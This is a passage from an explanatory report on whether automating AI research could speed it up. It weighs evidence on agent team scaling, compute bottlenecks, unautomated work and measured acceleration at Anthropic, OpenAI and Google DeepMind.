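| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the number of agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points beyond that. Returns diminished, but adding agents didn't make results worse, even at the largest team size.

The times are more useful for estimating λ. On pandoc, 8 agents passed the 30% mark by the 90-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies a λ of roughly 0.4. This is within the range of 0.15 to 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden chose for their simulations. The estimate is rough because it comes from one program and widely spaced checks. Rebuilding a program with a known target is also probably easier to divide among agents than finding a new way to train AI.

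Zarov and colleagues found a similar exponent on a much smaller scale. The amount of code their organisations wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed answer or specification, which suggests that extra workers help more when there are many approaches to try. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The chief executive's own contribution also lowers the exponent, since output that grew in exact proportion to the whole team would have produced an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1.

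Larger groups have worked on harder problems, but the comparisons between group sizes are less informative. Zarov and colleagues report that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with diminishing returns. The OpenAI group that produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, and its human researchers moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another. This is evidence that a very large group can do important research, but not of how much a smaller one would have achieved.

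Tests on AI research itself have used small teams, and their results disagree. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four parallel agents did better than one on three tasks, but not on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. In *AutoScientists*, teams working on a similar task needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. Agents have also worked on NanoGPT, the problem Trammell suggested. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks and cut the number of training steps needed from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. The company didn't compare teams of different sizes, so nobody yet has the curve that Trammell wants.

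There is some evidence that developers can raise the limit. The model trained by Zarov and colleagues scored higher on 12 of 16 benchmarks when it worked in an organisation with eight specialists. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of the 16, so training a model for teamwork seems to matter a great deal. Commercial tools are also handling larger teams, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Code can now start hundreds of agents in one session. But there may not be useful work for all of them, and Zarov and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which teamwork helped less as the individual agents became stronger.

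The ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once could matter as much as λ. Suppose a developer replaces 1,000 human researchers with 20 million automated ones of the same ability and speed. If λ is 0.4 at every scale, research becomes about 50 times as fast. If the ceiling is 100,000 researchers, it becomes about six times as fast, which is just enough for three years of progress in one year on fixed compute. Both calculations extend a rough estimate far beyond 1,024 agents, the most anyone has tested in this way, and assume that the researchers have enough compute for their experiments.

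## Whether compute and unautomated work hold research back

A developer that replaced 1,000 human researchers with 20 million automated ones would have no more chips for experiments than before, so each researcher would have one twenty-thousandth as many. If the automated researchers couldn't do every part of the research, they would also have to wait for people to do the rest. Either limit could keep AI near human level long after developers had automated most of their research.

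### More researchers on the same chips

AI researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it, which takes a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

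Suppose a team has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 tests a month, and then hires 900 more people. If every idea needs its own test, the team still tests only 100 ideas a month, and the new hires add almost nothing. In that case labour and compute are complements, meaning more of one helps little without more of the other. But the new hires might spot bad ideas before anyone tests them, or make each test run on a tenth of the compute. If the team could then evaluate 1,000 ideas a month on the same chips, labour and compute would be substitutes.

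Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If C is compute, L is labour and both start at 1 with equal weight, a standard formula is:

research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table keeps compute fixed and increases only labour.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
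|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

At a σ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. At 0.9, labour and compute are still complements, but effort could rise several hundredfold before reaching its ceiling. A σ below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration, but it might not prevent a burst of progress large enough to end the human-level stage.

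### Whitfill and Wu's opposite answers

The main attempt to estimate σ for AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They first show how σ changes the condition for explosive growth through software alone. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort (r) only need to be above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1 divided by labour's weight, or above 3 if that weight is a third. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

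They then collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research and training. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by increasing their compute per employee by a larger proportion than the relative price changed, σ is above 1.

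Whitfill and Wu analysed these data with two models. The baseline model combines labour with raw compute, and the frontier-experiments model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. Such experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a company's wages and staff numbers stay the same while the price of compute halves, and that the company uses ten times as much compute as before for both research and its largest training run.

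| | Baseline model | Frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers work with | Units of compute | Tests near the size of the largest run |
| Change in its price | Half as much | Five times as much |
| Change in the amount per researcher | Ten times as much | No change |
| σ in this simplified case | 3.3 | 0 |
| Whitfill and Wu's estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |

In the baseline model, the company bought far more compute when it became cheaper, so compute looks like a good substitute for labour. In the frontier-experiments model, the company ran just as many experiments after they became five times as expensive, as it would if researchers couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu's results follow the same pattern. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but their estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

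Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if it stayed constant, because the calculation relies on changes over time. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-size tests never changes. The result near zero therefore comes partly from the assumption, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

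The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to about 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, and neither figure is clearly different from 1. The frontier-experiments estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

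### Can small tests predict large runs?

The choice between the two models depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, better algorithms alone won't remove the compute limit. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms make tests and training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If a developer uses the compute this saves to train a better AI system, a full-size test of that system will need as much compute as before.

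Companies could do more research with the same compute if they learned more from small tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts what will happen at full size, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. Continued improvement would matter, because if automated researchers kept finding ways to learn from even smaller tests, the number of useful tests could keep growing on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and could plausibly get better at it.

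But some improvements hardly show up in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms made the main stage of training 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the largest. Over four years, that would be a fivefold gain for small models and a 39-fold gain for large ones. Researchers who ran only small tests would have missed most of the improvement.

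Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this is evidence against an explosion on fixed compute. He thinks it inflates estimates of r only slightly, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data. Even if he is right about how they measure past progress, a small test could still miss a method that works only at large scale.

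Some forecasts assume from the start whether compute limits research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion through software alone. The model is useful for estimating what would happen if compute grew more slowly, but it can't show that software progress depends on compute.

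### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high.

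This supports the view that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. It also suggests that outside estimates of software progress may be too low. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* compared models' abilities with estimates of their training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold each year. This is the source of the 4.5-month doubling time in the worked examples. If recent models used less compute than estimated, better software must explain more of their improvement.

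But Anthropic may have used far more compute on the experiments that led to its methods than on the modest final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so compute for experiments was probably growing fast while researchers made these advances. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account therefore weakens the claim that progress needs much larger training runs, but progress may still need more compute for experiments.

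### Work that AI can't yet do

Unautomated tasks could slow research even if compute were unlimited. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it S times as fast. Then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

If a project used to take 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast, that work now takes 0.8 days. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 20.8 days and is only about 4.8 times as fast. This calculation has the same form as Amdahl's law, with unautomated work in place of steps that have to happen in sequence.

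| Share of the work that AI does (f) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | No limit |

With 80% of the work automated, making AI a million times as fast rather than a hundred would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.8 times to 5. Automating half of the remaining work instead would raise it to 9.2. The maximum speed-up doubles each time the unautomated share halves, so automating the last few per cent can add more speed than automating all the rest. A company that automated 95% of its research could see a large but manageable acceleration, then become several times faster again when AI learned to do the remaining 5%.

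*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from progress in efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks). Only greater capability raises the limit in the table, so if a system can't choose good research projects, running copies of it faster or with less compute would soon stop helping.

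The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of labour, compute for experiments and larger training runs. The formula gives the same overall speedup if engineering makes up between 35% and 44% of the whole.

### Jones's model of research

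A research laboratory can speed up more than the simple formula predicts if it moves money to the slow tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones includes this shift in spending in a general model of research (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025). If AI takes over half of the tasks at almost no cost, the formula gives a speed-up of at most 2. In Jones's model, the laboratory can also spend twice as much on each remaining task, which doubles the speed again, for a total speed-up of 4.

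Jones's model has three main inputs: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In the main example, machines account for a third of research spending and bottlenecks are about as strong as in Amdahl's law. The table shows the limit if machines become infinitely productive at every task they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest speed-up |
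|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. Near that minimum, they would have to be almost infinitely productive, but if they took over 80%, being about ten times as productive as today would be enough. Jones concludes that the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, so an AI that is a genius at a minority of tasks would not transform a field.

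These limits assume that all machines improve, including telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of what machines do now and the other machines stay the same, infinite intelligence speeds up research by just 44%. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller ones in fields that depend on experiments. AI research involves both thinking and experiments, and the computers that run its experiments are its equivalent of the telescope.

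The estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are is the weakest part of this calculation. Jones bases it on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study measured how people's contributions to a team combine, not what happens when machines take over some of the work. Jones also points out that computers have made statistical calculations vastly faster without a similar leap in economics. That supports the idea that bottlenecks hold research back, but it doesn't provide an estimate of their strength in AI research.

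Software itself can have bottlenecks. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process a hundred times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. They expect the first gains where results are easy to check, such as running finished models more efficiently. New model designs are harder to check. For some months, a growth spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

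### When software also improves hardware

The compute limit would rise if AI also helped companies build more and better chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software speeds up hardware research, and better hardware gives software researchers more compute. In a second, financial loop, a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

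In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output still reaches infinity within six years. Ord showed that a minimum generation time would prevent literal infinity. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the same work in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if every sector automates the same share.

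These shares are far lower than Jones's, but the two models measure different things. Jones calculates how much faster research becomes immediately after AI takes over some tasks. Davidson and colleagues calculate whether growth then keeps speeding up, which can begin with a small initial speedup. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

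The hardware loop also takes longer. Companies have to build chip factories and power plants, and firms outside the AI industry have to adopt the technology, which they have often done slowly. This loop might shorten a human-level stage from several decades to several years, but is unlikely to shorten it to a few months.

### Training time and data

Long training runs set a minimum time between model generations, unless developers improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training or use more efficient methods to finish the main training sooner. A tenfold gain in efficiency could reduce a 90-day run to nine days, or produce a much better model in 90 days, but the developer can't get the full benefit of both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this trade-off across the whole industry. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits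 how quickly gains can build on one another. But if companies share their improvements, progress can become self-sustaining across the industry even when it wouldn't within any one company.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers already have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, but it suits biology less because experiments there are slow and their results are noisy.

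Better use of existing text can help too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from choosing and filtering text, which automated researchers could do. But the largest run used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the balance may differ in the biggest models.

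If these workarounds succeed only where answers are easy to check, AI could become far better than people at improving algorithms while staying near human level in medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The human-level stage would then end at different times in different kinds of work.

### Data that could settle the compute question

Companies could settle much of the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two models by publishing the sizes of their experiments over several years. If the largest training runs had grown a hundredfold while researchers kept choosing good methods with tests of the same size, the baseline model would be closer to the truth. If the tests had also had to grow a hundredfold, the frontier-experiments model would be closer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes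 a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but one snapshot can't show this trend.

Companies could also publish how well their methods work at several scales. The most useful records would include failed methods, since a list of successes can't show how often small tests misled researchers.

As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. The answers might be hard to interpret. With the equal weights used earlier, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The gap is wider with ten times the researchers, which raises effort 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. Few companies could hire ten times as many people for an experiment,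 but they could randomly assign ten times as many AI agents to some teams and ten times as much compute to others, then compare what the teams achieve.

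## What the AI laboratories' data show

AI companies already have much of the data that could show whether their research is speeding up. They can measure activity by counting the code their staff write, the tasks their agents finish and the experiments they run. They also have their newest models' test results, which are a better guide to the pace of progress, because a company might write eight times as much code and still improve its models only slightly faster.

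### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluation organisation METR carried out the most detailed outside study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

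Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

The main public evidence is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic has its own version. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability together, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. To look for acceleration, they fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. If scores had risen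 by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

| METR's calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the third row comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Nobody knows for certain whether the step from easy questions to moderate ones is as large as the step from hard questions to very hard ones, and a scale with larger steps between the hardest questions makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

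Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace.

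### Competing explanations

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If these figures are right, Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, and would have been progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without the extra help from AI. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share.

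The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may just have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they weren't good enough. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

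This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI help mattered in late 2025, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then. The next year of scores should help separate the two explanations. If reasoning training was the cause, Anthropic's scores should continue along a steeper but fairly straight line. If AI help is the cause and keeps growing, the line should get steeper again, unless something else holds the research back.

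METR may have had better evidence on this point, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help its competitors move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

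Anthropic's earlier public statements were vaguer than its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Readers of the public report would probably have thought the company was further from a doubling than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

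### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published more about how much its research staff use AI. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. In November, the company reported a median of $2,400. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person worked.

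Some of this activity seems to have removed obstacles. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. But the company's compute grew a lot over the same period, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures.

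Task success is a better measure of how useful the agents are. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

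Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose that agents succeed at 80% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If a fifth of the tasks are routine, the overall success rate is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

If researchers learn what agents are good at and half of the tasks become routine, the rate rises to 45% even though the agents haven't improved. But OpenAI says that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level work than they did in January, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

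AI agents still need people's help with long tasks. Between roughly February and July, someone intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This could save researchers a lot of time, but they would still have to decide what to investigate.

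### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and investment in the organisation.

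Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI help had replaced another source of progress that was running out, or if most of the benefit came after the October figures. But the October report deserves more weight because it included measurements and the interview didn't.

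Google DeepMind's figures also fit Narayanan's argument that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster this would make research. (Kwa was giving a personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.) The simplest version of the calculation has three steps:

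1. Researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding.
2. Coding and other work each have a weight of one half, so eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^½, or about 2.8 times, as productive.
3. Progress also depends on compute. With a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research as a whole becomes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times, as fast.

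The result is much smaller if some of the extra code isn't useful. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. The table applies the same three steps to each case.

| Assumption about the extra code | Increase in useful code | Researcher productivity | Overall pace of research |
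|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half has little value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa found that the 2.8 figure barely changes if coding and other research work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. The eightfold increase in code suggests that extra code was useful even without an equal increase in everything else. Otherwise, researchers would have moved their time away from coding as it got faster, and even instant coding could only have doubled the amount they wrote.

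That reasoning holds only if researchers spend their time where it helps research most, and they may not. With agents, writing software that nobody badly needs takes little effort and is often fun, and managers can easily count lines of code. The case for a researcher gain above 2 therefore depends on the quality of the code, which Anthropic could check by having people review a random sample.

### Asking people how much faster they work

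Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, respondents estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also given little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

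METR's own research gives a strong reason for this caution. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI only on randomly selected tasks. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Since these were probably the people who gained most from it, the results are likely to understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't accurately time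 people who ran several agents at once.

People can also correctly estimate how much time they save on a task but misjudge how much the task adds to their research. If an agent makes a set of charts in an hour that would have taken a researcher a day, the researcher may feel eight times as fast. But if nobody would have bothered to make the charts by hand, they may add almost nothing to the research. Some of the extra work that AI makes easy is valuable, though. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of their ideas.

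### Time horizons and their ceiling

Benchmarks avoid the problem of self-reports, and METR's best-known one measures the length of tasks that AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model has a two-hour horizon if it has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes, which may be much less than two hours.

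To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A model with an even chance of success overall may still do much better on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

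The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated in early 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every three and a half months for models released since 2024, a tenfold rise each year instead of threefold. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and developers couldn't keep expanding it so quickly.

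METR's measure can no longer show clearly whether this happened. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. At the faster pace, a 16-hour horizon in May would become about 64 hours by December. To test that properly, METR would need many tasks that take an expert eight working days or more, and would have to pay people to complete them. Anthropic's capability index has a milder version of this problem, because the company's models are nearing full marks on more of the benchmarks.

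METR's tasks differ from real research in ways that better measurement would not change. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. The people whose completion times serve as the human baseline know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires rather than to experienced staff. METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI can take over well-defined parts of research, but weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

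### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks that a doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. AI capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
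2. Software progress depends on research labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which is about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need still more help to keep going at the new pace, perhaps ten times as much labour as without AI.

Cotra means that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than a team of ten. If the help from AI keeps growing, progress could compound very quickly, and a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

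A tenfold gain is close to the staff's own estimate but hard to reconcile with some of METR's other findings. By the formula for unautomated work, a gain that large would require AI to do at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. But METR found that AI couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

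Cotra's third step leads to a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In the past, growth in staff and compute roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If software now improves twice as fast, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, and AI has to make up the difference. OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, according to the rates that Ho and Whitfill used. If labour and compute have equal weight and both keep growing as before, the help from AI must grow each year by:

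3.7 × 2.3 ≈ 8.6 times

That is only enough to hold software progress at twice its old pace. Progress keeps accelerating if AI's contribution grows faster than this and slows again if it grows more slowly. This threshold depends heavily on the weight of labour and the size of the speed-up.

| Weight of labour in research | Yearly growth in AI help needed to hold software progress at 2 times the old pace | Needed to hold it at 2.5 times |
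|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 4.5 times | 9.5 times |
| One half | 8.6 times | 25 times |
| One third | 31 times | 180 times |

If a tenfold gain in labour all came in the year to October 2026, it would be above three of these six thresholds, one of them only barely, and well below the other three. A gain closer to Kwa's 2.8 would be below all six. The threshold for a software-driven intelligence explosion would be higher still, because compute and staff wouldn't be growing. With equal weights, AI's contribution would then have to grow about 74-fold a year to keep software progress at twice the old pace.

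*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the threshold must be met again every year. With equal weights, keeping software progress at twice its old pace would require a tenfold gain in October 2026 to grow to 86-fold by October 2027. People could then account for no more than about 1.2% of the work, unless laboratories moved much of their money and staff to the remaining tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

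## Whether fast progress comes in sudden jumps

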